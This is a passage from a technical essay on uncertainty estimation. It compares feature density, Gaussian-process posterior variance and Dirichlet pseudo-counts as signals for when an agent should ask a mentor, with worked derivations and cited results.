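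Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, make the dependence on a local count rigorous. Let m be the number of training inputs within distance ρ of z. For a kernel that depends only on distance, decreases with it and has prior variance 1,

v(z) ≤ 1 − k(ρ)² / (1 + σ²/m).

The proof uses the fact that extra data never increase the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. We can therefore ignore every example outside the ball and treat those inside as if they lay on its edge. With σ² = 1 and a radius one tenth of the length scale, the bound is about 0.5 for one neighbour and 0.02 for a hundred. The number of examples in a small ball, m, is about n times the density times the ball's volume. As n grows, the variance tends to zero at any z with positive density all around it.

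Having many neighbours guarantees a low variance, but the variance can also be low with few neighbours. Lederer and colleagues also note that the neighbours need not surround z, since enough data along a line through it also ensures a low variance. Some engineers reverse the relation and use posterior variance to measure data density, as in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023).

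### Leverage scores and the Christoffel function

In Gaussian process regression, the posterior variance at a training input is exactly the noise variance σ² times the input's leverage, a score statisticians have long used to find influential observations. The leverage of a training example is how much the prediction at that example would move if its label moved by one unit. An isolated example has high leverage because it largely determines its own prediction, while an example with many close neighbours has low leverage because their labels also constrain the prediction.

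The idea extends to inputs outside the training set. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, study a version of leverage, here written L_λ(z), which depends on the density p that the training inputs come from and not on the particular sample. They express its inverse, the regularised Christoffel function, as the solution of a minimisation problem:

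1/L_λ(z) = the minimum of ∫ g(u)² p(u) du + λ‖g‖² over all functions g with g(z) = 1.

‖g‖ is the kernel's norm, which is larger for rougher functions. For a Bayesian, g is a possible error in the current prediction, scaled to equal one unit at z. The integral measures how much that error would show up in the data, and the second term measures how implausible it is under the prior. If some g makes both terms small, the error is consistent with both the data and the prior, so the prediction at z should be uncertain.

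Their theorem covers Sobolev kernels of smoothness s, whose norm penalises derivatives up to order s. The smoothness must exceed d/2, where d is the number of features. The Matérn kernels, which are popular in spatial statistics, belong to this family. At any z where the density is positive and continuous, as λ goes to zero,

L_λ(z) ≈ q₀ λ^(−d/2s) p(z)^(d/2s − 1),

where q₀ depends on the kernel but not on z. The exponent of p(z) is negative, so leverage rises as density falls.

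A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Let g be a bump of height 1 and width h around z. It covers a volume of about h^d, so the integral is about p(z)h^d. Its derivatives of order s are about h^(−s), so the roughness penalty is about λh^(d − 2s). As h grows, the bump covers more of the data and the penalty falls. The two terms balance at h = (λ/p(z))^(1/2s), where the total is of order λ^(d/2s) p(z)^(1 − d/2s), the inverse of the leverage in the theorem.

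To get from leverage to posterior variance, set λ = σ²/n. If one computes the leverage from the training inputs themselves, v(z) = λL_λ(z) holds exactly. Substituting the theorem's leverage instead gives

v(z) ≈ q₀ (σ² / (n p(z)))^(1 − d/2s).

So the variance depends on n and p(z) only through their product. About n p(z) h^d training examples lie within the bump's width, and the model in effect averages their noise, which leaves a variance of about σ²/(n p(z) h^d). The product n p(z) is a pseudo-count, which some classifiers use as the parameter of a Dirichlet distribution.

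### What a hundredfold drop in density does

Take d = 2 features and smoothness s = 2. The exponent is then 1 − 2/4 = 1/2, so the variance is proportional to the square root of σ²/(n p(z)). If the density at one input is a hundred times lower than at another, its variance is ten times higher. The ratio depends heavily on how smooth the model expects the answer to be:

| Smoothness s, for d = 2 | Exponent 1 − d/2s | Increase in variance when density falls a hundredfold |
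|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.75 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.9 | 63 times |

In each row, a hundred times as much data cancels the drop in density. Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples, with a density of 0.1 at a common input and 0.001 at a rare one. The product n p(z) is then 1,000 at the common input and 10 at the rare one. With a million examples from the same distribution, the density at the rare input is still 0.001, but n p(z) there rises to 1,000, and the model's variance is as low as it was at the common input with 10,000 examples.

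This is a problem for a deference rule that compares density with a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would flag the rare input in both cases, although the larger data set has removed nine tenths of the variance there. Setting the threshold to flag 1% of familiar inputs doesn't help, because the agent will keep asking about that 1% however much it has learned. To track the posterior variance, an engineer would have to apply the threshold to n p(z) or lower the density threshold as the data set grows.

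### How far the substitution holds

Setting λ = σ²/n in the theorem is a heuristic step. The theorem uses the population covariance, computed from p itself, and lets λ shrink separately. A real posterior uses the covariance of n examples, and its λ shrinks only because n grows. Pauwels and colleagues bound the error from using a sample by a quantity of order 1/(λ²√n), which they acknowledge is loose. With λ = σ²/n, that bound grows with n, so it doesn't justify the step.

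Le Gratiet and Garnier (2012), in *Regularity dependence of the rate of convergence of the learning curve*, prove that the posterior variance of a Gaussian process converges to the population formula, but they let the noise variance σ² grow in proportion to the number of examples n, so that σ²/n stays fixed. This assumption suits computer simulations in which a fixed budget allows either many noisy runs or a few precise ones. The result suggests but doesn't prove that the same convergence holds for an ordinary data set, where the noise variance stays the same as examples accumulate.

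Chen and Yang (2021), in *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression*, analyze leverage scores computed from an actual sample. They find that the scores at the training inputs scale with the same power of the density, capped where the density is very low. Substituting λ = σ²/n into their error bound shows that the relative error still goes to zero for independently drawn inputs, provided s exceeds both d and 2. The example with d = 2 and s = 2 falls just outside that range. With s = 3 instead, the condition would hold, and a hundredfold drop in density would raise the variance by a factor of about 22.

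Chen and Yang also tested a formula that uses only the kernel and the estimated density at each point. They ran it on three public data sets of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 points, small enough to compute the exact leverage scores. On average the formula's scores, rescaled to sum to one, were within 4% of the exact ones, and for about 90% of the points they were between 0.77 and 1.26 times the exact value. This is good evidence that density can stand in for posterior variance on real data. However, these data sets were ordinary tables of measurements, and Chen and Yang warn that all such methods deteriorate as the number of dimensions grows. A network's feature vector may have several hundred dimensions, and with d = 300 the theorem would require a smoothness above 150.

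### Outside the support

The support of p is the region where training inputs can occur. Outside it the density is zero, and the power law would give an infinite variance. The true variance can't exceed the prior variance k(z, z), so the formula stops applying there. The minimisation problem shows what happens instead. If z lies in a gap in the data, some bump g fits entirely inside the gap. No training example falls where g differs from zero, so the integral vanishes and only the penalty λ‖g‖² remains. The leverage is then at least 1/(λ‖g‖²), and multiplying by λ gives

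v(z) ≥ 1/‖g‖².

This lower bound doesn't depend on n. More data from the same distribution reduce the variance wherever the density is positive, but they can't reduce it below the bound inside the gap. In Young's division of uncertainty, this is the part that only data from a different distribution would remove. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that it should count as epistemic at all, since no amount of data from the actual task would reduce it. It is the most useful part of the signal for an agent deciding whether to ask, because the density is zero and the variance stays high, so both scores indicate that the agent has no evidence about the answer.

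The argument holds only if the kernel allows functions that are zero at all the data points but rise inside the gap. Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, show that this condition matters when there is no noise. With Matérn kernels, the variance at z goes to zero only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to z. With the squared-exponential kernel, it goes to zero everywhere once the training inputs fill any region, however small, because functions under that kernel are so smooth that their values in one region determine them everywhere else.

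So the analogy eventually fails for the kernel D'Angelo and Henning used to draw it. With a limited number of noisy observations, the variance several length scales from the data usually stays close to its prior value, as in their plots, but no theorem guarantees this as the data grow. Pauwels and colleagues likewise conjecture that their power law fails for the squared-exponential kernel. In their simulations with this kernel, a jump in the density affected the leverage well away from the jump, while with Matérn kernels the effect stayed local.

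### The conditions behind the agreement

The derivations treat the feature map as fixed, but a real network learns its features from data, so a full posterior would include uncertainty about them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) tries to extend the argument to that uncertainty for models that process images and text. It assumes that the features respond linearly to small changes in the network's weights, that they respond less where training data are dense, and that density in feature space reflects density among the inputs. The second assumption holds only on average, so a particular input in a dense region may still have high uncertainty.

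The results for Gaussian processes also require a translation-invariant kernel, one that depends only on the difference z − z′. The prior variance is then the same everywhere, and data have the same influence on their surroundings wherever they lie. Without this property, two inputs with equal density can have different posterior variances. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the kernels corresponding to common network architectures generally lack this property.

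Density alone determines the ranking because the noise is constant. If the noise variance σ²(z) instead changes slowly across feature space, the same scaling argument applies with n p(z)/σ²(z) in place of n p(z)/σ². A region where the noise variance is a hundred times higher then needs a hundred times as many examples to reach the same posterior variance. If the two regions hold equal numbers of examples per unit of volume, they would get the same density score and so be ranked as equally well known.

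Finally, the model has to be correct. Lederer and colleagues state that the expected squared error equals the posterior variance plus the noise if the true function is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process. A kernel that favors smooth functions will give a low variance in a dense region even if the true function oscillates there, as in the earlier example from Paplhám and colleagues. The labels can reveal such a mistake. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) argues that posterior variance is a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty when the kernel makes the observed labels more probable. The labels therefore matter through the choice of kernel, which a density fitted to the features does not take into account.

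## When density and Bayesian uncertainty disagree

Density agrees with posterior variance only under certain conditions on the prior, the labels and the shape of the fitted density. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that a feature density or Mahalanobis distance generally doesn't define a posterior over functions. In each of five simple cases, one of the conditions fails, and an agent might ask its mentor if it used one score but act alone if it used the other.

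### One observation that settles every input

Suppose an agent knows that the true function is either g or h, and that the two differ at every input. The training data come from g, but cover only a bounded region. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe point out in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) that once the data identify g, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even outside that region.

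If p is the posterior probability of g, the posterior variance at z is

v(z) = p(1 − p)(g(z) − h(z))²,

and the density at z plays no part in it. Without noise, a single observation settles p. With noise, suppose that g and h start out equally likely and lie two noise standard deviations apart everywhere. Each observation then adds 2, on average, to the log odds in favour of g. After five observations the odds are typically about 22,000 to 1, and the variance is below a thousandth of the noise variance, even at an input a million units from the data.

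This case violates the assumption that observations are informative only about nearby inputs. Under the squared-exponential kernel, function values at distant inputs are almost independent, but when g and h are the only candidates, the prior correlation between the values at any two inputs is +1 or −1.

### A periodic function and the cost of caution

A Gaussian process can also connect distant inputs. The periodic kernel

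k(z, z′) = exp(−2 sin²(π|z − z′|/T) / l²)

is translation-invariant, but the correlation returns to 1 after every full period T. After one observation with a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.09 at that input and also 0.09 a thousand periods away, where the density is practically zero. If the true function does repeat with period T, this low variance is justified.

D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with this kernel and with the squared-exponential one. Only the squared-exponential kernel gave a high variance away from the data, but the periodic kernel did better on every measure of fit and generalisation:

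| | Squared-exponential kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Training loss | 0.117 | 0.102 |
| KL divergence of posterior from prior | 8.34 | 7.23 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.563 | 0.519 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −31.5 | −27.1 |

The PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the expected loss of a function drawn from the posterior, and it holds with 99% probability over training sets. It rises with the training loss and with the KL divergence, which measures how far the data moved the model from its prior. The log marginal likelihood is the log of the probability density of the observed labels under the prior. The difference of 4.4 means the labels were about 80 times more probable under the periodic prior.

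D'Angelo and Henning infer a trade-off between generalising well and being uncertain away from the data. Prior knowledge improves generalisation by ruling out functions, but some of the excluded functions would have disagreed with the rest in regions without data, so a designer who wants high variance there has to keep them.

The bounds add little to this argument. D'Angelo and Henning explain that a bound limits the loss of the averaged prediction only if it is below 0.5, and both bounds are above 0.5. The test errors are better evidence, though they come from one small example. The trade-off also concerns novelty detection more than knowing when to ask. As long as the function is periodic, the model needs no help far from the data, and high variance there would waste the mentor's time. The danger is a wrong prior. If the true period is 1% longer than T, the predictions are half a period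 out of step after about 50 periods, but the variance is as low as before.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when they trained an image classifier to assign equal probabilities to all its classes for a set of foreign images. This helped it detect most kinds of unseen classes, but its accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. However, when they compared 54 existing classifiers, the more accurate ones were generally better at detecting foreign images too. The trade-off therefore applies when the prior or the training objective changes and the data stay fixed, while broader training can improve both accuracy and detection.

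### A gap that a straight line crosses

In the third case, half of the training inputs come from a normal distribution with mean −5 and variance 1, and the other half from one with mean +5 and variance 1. The model is a linear regression. At z = 0, the density of this mixture is about 134,000 times lower than at a cluster centre. The pooled inputs have mean 0 and variance 26, so the linear formula gives

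v(0) = σ²/n and v(5) = (σ²/n)(1 + 25/26).

The posterior variance in the empty middle, at z = 0, is about half that at a cluster centre. Further out, at z = 9.86, the density is the same as in the middle, but the posterior variance is 4.7 times as high. No density threshold could separate these two inputs. As before, a single Gaussian fitted to the pooled data would have matched the linear model exactly.

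Linear classifiers can also behave this way. In the earlier example with classes centred at 0 and 6, the density at z = 12 was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A Bayesian classifier has almost no epistemic uncertainty there if its posterior leaves almost no doubt about which class lies on which side of the boundary. Grünefeld and colleagues go further and claim that a linear classifier can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its boundary, however distant the input is from the training data. This is too strong when there is more than one feature, because a small error in the boundary's tilt can change the label of an input far along it. For example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1000, a weight of −0.01 on x₂ contributes −10 to the score, which outweighs the 5 contributed by a weight of 5 on x₁.

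### The priors of common networks

A neural network with random weights is a random function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. As the layers become wider, this prior approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's activation function, and the exact posterior variance can then be computed for regression. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. For one hidden layer without bias terms, the kernel is proportional to

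‖z‖ ‖z′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between z and z′.

This kernel depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them instead of the distance between them. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so the values at z and cz have correlation 1 however far apart the two points are. The posterior variance at cz is c² times the variance at z, whatever the density at either point. Moving from a cluster towards the origin therefore lowers the variance, even if there is no data near the origin. Bias terms weaken this effect, but the prior variance still grows with the length of the input.

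D'Angelo and Henning computed these variances for small two-dimensional problems. With two clusters of data, the ReLU network learned the task well, but its posterior variance did not follow the density. With two concentric rings, the variance did not rise in the empty centre or between the rings. Sampling the weights of ordinary-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely, gave similar results, so poor approximate inference is unlikely to explain the mismatch. For networks with cosine activations, whose kernel resembles the squared-exponential one, the variance did follow the density.

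On images of handwritten digits, kernels similar to the squared exponential had the best test accuracy but were no better than the other kernels at detecting foreign images. Some foreign images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits. A distance-based kernel is therefore useful only if the distance reflects relevant differences, which is one reason to measure distance between learned features rather than pixels.

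Other Bayesian methods also produce low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) lists high epistemic uncertainty in such regions as one of three properties that researchers broadly expect. Its method has this property with logistic regression, but not on two standard datasets of curved, interlocking clusters. On those datasets, the underlying model, TabPFN, gives both classes equal probability far from the data, and the method attributes most of this uncertainty to noise. An agent that asked only when its epistemic uncertainty was high would act without asking in these regions, although its model's output doesn't indicate which class is right.

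### More data from the same distribution

The fourth case can occur with an ordinary prior. More data from the same distribution lower the posterior variance but leave the density about the same. According to *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), the variance of the predictions should vanish as the sample size n grows if the network is correctly specified.

Li and colleagues use this shrinkage to argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect foreign inputs. They reason that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses onto one set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unseen classes still exist. To illustrate this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a new last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior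 over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted, and detection worsened until it was close to that of a single best-fitting model.

This seems to contradict the earlier result that the variance in a gap stays above a fixed bound however much data arrives. The two results hold for different priors:

| Prior | Posterior variance outside the data's support, given unlimited data |
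|---|---|
| Two known functions | Falls to zero |
| Linear, with data that vary in every feature direction | Falls to zero |
| Linear, with data that are constant in one direction | Stays positive for inputs that differ in that direction |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | Falls to zero once the inputs fill any region |
| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | Stays positive |

Li and colleagues' last layer is linear in the features. In linear regression, the variance (σ²/n)(1 + M²) goes to zero at every fixed input as n grows, provided the training features vary in all directions. If one feature is always zero in training, the data contain no information about its weight, so the weight keeps its prior variance τ². A new input with a value of 2 on that feature then has a posterior variance of at least 4τ², however large the training set.

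The two Gaussian process rows restate the earlier result from Vazquez and Bect for noise-free data. The variance persists if the kernel's spectral density, which measures how much the prior's functions vary at each frequency, falls no faster than some power of the frequency, as it does for the Matérn kernels. The functions can then change so sharply that data outside a gap don't determine their values inside it. The squared-exponential kernel's spectral density falls too fast to meet this sufficient condition.

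The variance can rank inputs correctly even where it shrinks toward zero. In linear regression, an input at M = 10 always has 101 times the variance of an input at the mean. Both variances shrink as data accumulate, but the AUROC doesn't change. However, an agent that asks whenever v(z) exceeds a fixed threshold will eventually stop asking about either input.

Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these two effects. They plot the highest class probability after averaging over the posterior, which also reflects ordinary uncertainty about which of the three labels fits. When the posterior contracts, only this uncertainty remains. Their result shows that a Bayesian last layer loses its advantage over a single model as data accumulate, but not that the epistemic part ranks images worse.

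Mutual information isolates the epistemic part of uncertainty, and in at least one experiment it became a better detector with more data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained Bayesian networks on handwritten digits and tested how well they detected images from four other datasets. When the training set grew from 500 to 5,000 digits, the AUROC of mutual information rose from 82% to 94% for pictures of clothing, and it also rose for the other three datasets. Li and colleagues' argument assumes unlimited data, and 5,000 digits is far from that, so the result doesn't refute the argument but does limit where it applies in practice.

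Mutual information did much worse in Raina and Schmah's second experiment, which used 5,000 small colour photographs and a prior centred on pre-trained weights. It reached only 56% against images of textures, while the entropy of the averaged prediction reached 97%. If the prior was narrow, the networks had little room to disagree, which would fit D'Angelo and Henning's trade-off. Measured uncertainty can also be low when the data have not settled the answer. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that the epistemic uncertainty measured in large Bayesian networks can collapse even with little training data, when it should be high.

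### Dense data without the answer

In the fifth case the mismatch is reversed, with high density but an unknown answer. The formulas for posterior variance do not depend on label values, but they include only labelled inputs. Suppose a region contains 10,000 similar images that share the same unknown numerical answer, and an annotator has labelled only ten of them. With independent noise of variance 1 and a weak prior, the posterior variance is 0.1, whereas it would be 0.0001 if all the images were labelled. A density fitted to all the images is the same in both situations. If none of them has a label, the density is still high, but the variance stays at its prior value.

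DDU avoids part of this problem by fitting its Gaussians to labelled examples. Other monitors may fit a density to unlabelled recordings, which show what an agent has seen but not whether anyone told it what to do.

An agent can also have plenty of labels that don't settle the question it has to answer. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients, and an agent has to predict how much the drug would help a particular patient. The average difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients in the records is the sum of the drug's effect and a bias from how sick the patients were. If the effect and the bias have independent normal priors with variance 1, an agent with unlimited records learns their sum, but its posterior variance for the effect is still 1/2, however high the density is for patients of exactly this kind.

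A Bayesian model can also fail to capture this problem. If it leaves out the bias and equates the recorded difference with the drug's effect, its posterior variance falls to zero around the wrong answer.

### When the posterior is falsely sure

Given that last possibility, defenders of density can reply that posterior variance may be the wrong standard for judging it. D'Angelo and Henning assume that the true function is among the model's hypotheses, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) likewise treats mutual information as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. Real models seldom meet this requirement exactly. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior in a model with a fixed number of parameters, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that they generally don't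 correct a misspecified model.

*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fits a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 noisy observations of a sine wave. With more observations, the posterior becomes more concentrated around a line that is wrong.

In the third case, with clusters at −5 and +5, low density could signal an error that the posterior doesn't. Suppose the true function is flat within both clusters but has a tall bump at 0. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the linear model's posterior standard deviation at 0 is only 0.03. The training data probably wouldn't include points near the bump, since the expected number of inputs within one unit of 0 is about 0.03. The low density at 0 would correctly lead the agent to ask.

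Density does not reveal the line's error on the sine wave, because the line is wrong in the middle of the data, where density is high. The labels can reveal it. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* gives two signs of such an error, which are intervals that contain too few of the observations and errors that fall mostly on one side of the prediction. These checks need labelled data, and density identifies the inputs where there are too few data to carry them out.

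Another remedy is to change the updating rule. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes posteriors that converge to whichever mixture of models predicts best. When the model is misspecified, that mixture generally includes more than one set of parameters. This could preserve some uncertainty about the sine wave, where no straight line fits the observations. It wouldn't help with the bump, because a straight line fits the data in both clusters and leaves no error for the method to respond to.

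A Bayesian with a wider prior, one that allows for bumps, would also be uncertain at 0. Under a Matérn kernel with a short length scale, for example, the posterior variance there is close to its prior value. This weakens the claim that density succeeds where Bayesian reasoning fails. Low density approximates the uncertainty of someone who expects data to be informative only about similar inputs, while the linear model encodes the opposite expectation. The data in the two clusters can't show which expectation is right about the gap, because the functions with and without the bump fit the data almost equally well.

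## Reading density as a number of observations

Multiplying density by the number of training examples gives a pseudo-count, which, unlike density alone, reflects how much data a model has seen. The pseudo-count can be read as the number of past observations that bear on the input, and statisticians have a standard way to turn such a number into uncertainty. But it depends on the scale of the features, so it can take almost any value when a network learns its own features.

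### From density to a distribution over class probabilities

Suppose Ben, who thinks every bias θ equally likely, watches 100 tosses of the coin and counts 90 heads. His new distribution over θ is a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 11, his two counts plus one each. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to any number of classes. It has one parameter α_c per class, and Bayesian updating simply adds each class's count to that class's parameter. If α_0 is the sum of the parameters, the probability of class c has mean α_c/α_0 and variance

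α_c(α_0 − α_c) / (α_0²(α_0 + 1)).

For Ben's coin, the probability of heads has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

An image classifier rarely meets the same image twice, so it has no such counts. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, derive a substitute from density:

1. An encoder network maps the input x to a short feature vector z, by default with six entries.
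2. For each class c, a normalising flow computes a density p(z|c). A normalising flow is a density model that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one through a chain of invertible steps, so its total probability remains 1.
3. The pseudo-count for class c is β_c = N_c p(z|c), where N_c is the number of training examples in the class.
4. The Dirichlet parameters are α_c = 1 + β_c. The 1 stands for a uniform prior.

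Each density integrates to 1, so the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to N_c over the feature space, and those for all classes together integrate to N, the size of the training set. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget. The more evidence the model assigns to regions with training data, the less remains for the rest. Older networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly had no such limit, so their designers had to train them on foreign inputs to keep the parameters low away from the data. In Posterior Network, the pseudo-counts approach zero far from the data, and the predicted probability of each of the C classes returns to 1/C.

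Because of the factor N_c, the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the density stays the same. Take two equally common classes that both have density 0.01 at some z. With 1,000 training examples, each class gets 5 pseudo-counts there, and the standard deviation of its probability is 0.14. With 100,000 examples, each class gets 500, and the standard deviation falls to 0.016.

Posterior Network detects foreign inputs well. Charpentier and colleagues trained it on measurements of motor currents, left two of the eleven classes out of training, and used the total α_0 to detect them. It reached 89% on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to the AUROC, against 51% for an ensemble. Without the flows it reached only 31%. With small colour photographs as training data and house numbers as foreign inputs, α_0 reached 78%, slightly below the 80% of the highest class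 probability (which also falls towards 1/C where there is little evidence). All these figures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, so they can't show whether 100 pseudo-observations are worth as much as 100 real ones.

### A count needs a volume

Suppose the pseudo-counts at some input are 90 and 10, like those for Ben's coin. Doubling every feature, from z to 2z, spreads the training data over 2⁶ = 64 times the volume in six dimensions, so every density falls to 1/64 of its old value.

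| Features | Pseudo-counts | Mean probability of the first class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 5,760 and 640 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Unchanged | 90 and 10 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Doubled | 1.4 and 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The model's uncertainty has grown sevenfold, although what it has learned is unchanged. An agent that asks its mentor whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would switch from acting to asking when the features are doubled.

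N_c p(z|c) depends on the scale of the features because density is probability per unit of volume. It is roughly the number of training examples in a region of volume 1 around z, and doubling every feature value changes which examples that region contains. A proper count would be N_c p(z|c)V for some chosen volume V, which in six dimensions would have to grow by a factor of 64 when the feature values double. Choosing V means deciding how close an example must be to an input to count as evidence about it. In a Gaussian process, the kernel's length scale sets this distance. Posterior Network in effect uses V = 1 in whatever units its encoder produces.

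Benchmarks for foreign inputs can't detect the problem, because dividing every density by 64 leaves the ranking by total evidence unchanged. Checking the class probabilities against the true labels can detect too little evidence, because the mean in the table moves noticeably when the evidence shrinks. But the mean hardly moves when the evidence grows, so a model with far too much evidence can still predict well and pass this check.

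The original pseudo-counts avoided this difficulty. They come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and designers often add an exploration bonus for states it has rarely visited. In a video game almost no screen recurs exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2016 to infer a count from a density model. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives after training on that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, with m visits to this screen out of n in total, then ρ = m/n and ρ′ = (m + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for m gives

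m = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

There are finitely many possible screens, so ρ is a probability and has no units. For continuous features, a small cell of volume v has probability v times the density q. As v shrinks, v cancels and the formula tends to q/(q′ − q), where q′ is the density after one more example. The count still depends implicitly on a volume, through how widely the density model spreads the effect of one example. But if that spread scales with the features, doubling them no longer changes the count.

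### Whether training fixes the scale

A defender of Posterior Network can reply that its units aren't arbitrary. Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the flows together, on a loss that depends on the size of the Dirichlet parameters, so the network can't double its features without affecting the loss. They also place a batch normalisation layer after the encoder, which rescales each feature to a variance of 1 across a batch of examples. When they fitted the flows to an already trained encoder without this layer, accuracy on the nine-class motor data fell to 15%. They suggest that the layer helps place feature vectors where the flows have some density.

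However, batch normalisation fixes the spread of all the data together, not of each class. If a class of 5,000 examples is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of the six features, the density at its centre is about 5.5 and the pseudo-count there is about 27,700, more than five times the number of examples in the class. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the pseudo-count would be about 430. The certainty budget doesn't prevent a pseudo-count from exceeding the class size, because it limits the total over the feature space, not the value at a point.

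That leaves the loss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out which parameters minimise it. Let π be the vector of class probabilities, q the Dirichlet distribution over π that the network outputs, and η_c the true probability of class c at some input. The expected loss there is

E_q[−Σ η_c log π_c] − λH(q),

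where H(q) is the entropy of q and λ a fixed weight. The first term improves when q concentrates on good predictions, and the second penalises concentration. Up to a constant, the sum equals λ times the KL divergence of q from a distribution proportional to Π π_c^(η_c/λ), so the minimum lies exactly at that distribution. It is a Dirichlet distribution with

α_c = 1 + η_c/λ.

The best pseudo-counts don't depend on the number of training examples. With η = (0.9, 0.1) and λ = 0.01, they are 90 and 10 whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million.

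Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵, which makes the target 100,000 pseudo-observations at every input. One of their data sets has 2,310 examples in seven classes, and they used 60% for training, or about 200 per class. The encoder can reach the target without exceeding the budget by packing a class's 200 examples into a volume of 0.002. In six dimensions, that is a cube with sides of about 0.35, which batch normalisation easily allows.

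The formula assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. The loss is almost flat once the evidence is large, so training may stop well short of the target. But Shen and colleagues also trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size and found that test accuracy rose while the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant. So joint training does push the scale towards a definite value, but λ determines that value. This defeats the purpose of the factor N_c, because when the training set doubles, the encoder can spread the features out until the pseudo-counts return to their earlier values.

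### Neighbours as repeated observations

Even with a sensible volume, adding neighbours to a Dirichlet distribution assumes that they are exchangeable with the new input, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the labels' joint probability. Tosses of one coin satisfy this assumption, but different images in the same region of feature space may not. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that a learner typically sees at most one label per input. One label isn't enough to estimate a probability, so the learner has to assume that nearby labels are representative. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, for example, treat the class probabilities as constant within a region.

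Suppose the counting region has two halves. In one half, every example belongs to class A, and in the other, 80% do. A hundred examples spread evenly over the region give pseudo-counts of 90 and 10, so the model's estimate of the probability of A is 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The true probability at the new input is either 1 or 0.8, about three standard deviations away. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.003, but the error remains about 0.1. A smaller region would reduce this error but contain fewer examples, so the volume should shrink as data accumulate.

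Learning the features from the same labels that are later counted causes a further problem. Suppose a network is large enough to memorise 1,000 images whose labels, A or B, came from tossing a fair coin. Training gathers the 500 images labelled A in one cluster and the 500 labelled B in another. If a new image lands in the A cluster and the counting region covers the whole cluster, its pseudo-counts are 500 and 0. The Dirichlet distribution then gives A a probability of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.002, although the true probability is ½. The model has used each label twice, first to position the image in feature space and then as evidence about other images in that region. The earlier result that shuffling labels leaves posterior variance unchanged doesn't apply here, because it assumes fixed features.

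The remedy is to count labelled examples that were not used to train the encoder. If 500 such images fall in the A cluster, about 250 will have each label, and the model will correctly estimate the probability of A as near ½, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Posterior Network counts the same examples it uses to train its encoder, and DDU fits its densities to the examples used to train its encoder.

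### Why labels don't reward an honest report

Posterior Network is an evidential deep learning method. In such methods, a single network learns from ordinary labels to output a second-order distribution. Bengs and colleagues ask whether any loss on these labels would make a learner's output represent its uncertainty faithfully.

The usual approach is to draw θ from the reported distribution, score it against the observed label, and average the result. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten. If Ben honestly reports his posterior, the beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4, his average log loss on these tosses is 0.655. Reporting complete certainty that θ = 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.611. For every convex loss, moving all the probability to the mean never makes the score worse, so the loss favours complete certainty regardless of the number of tosses.

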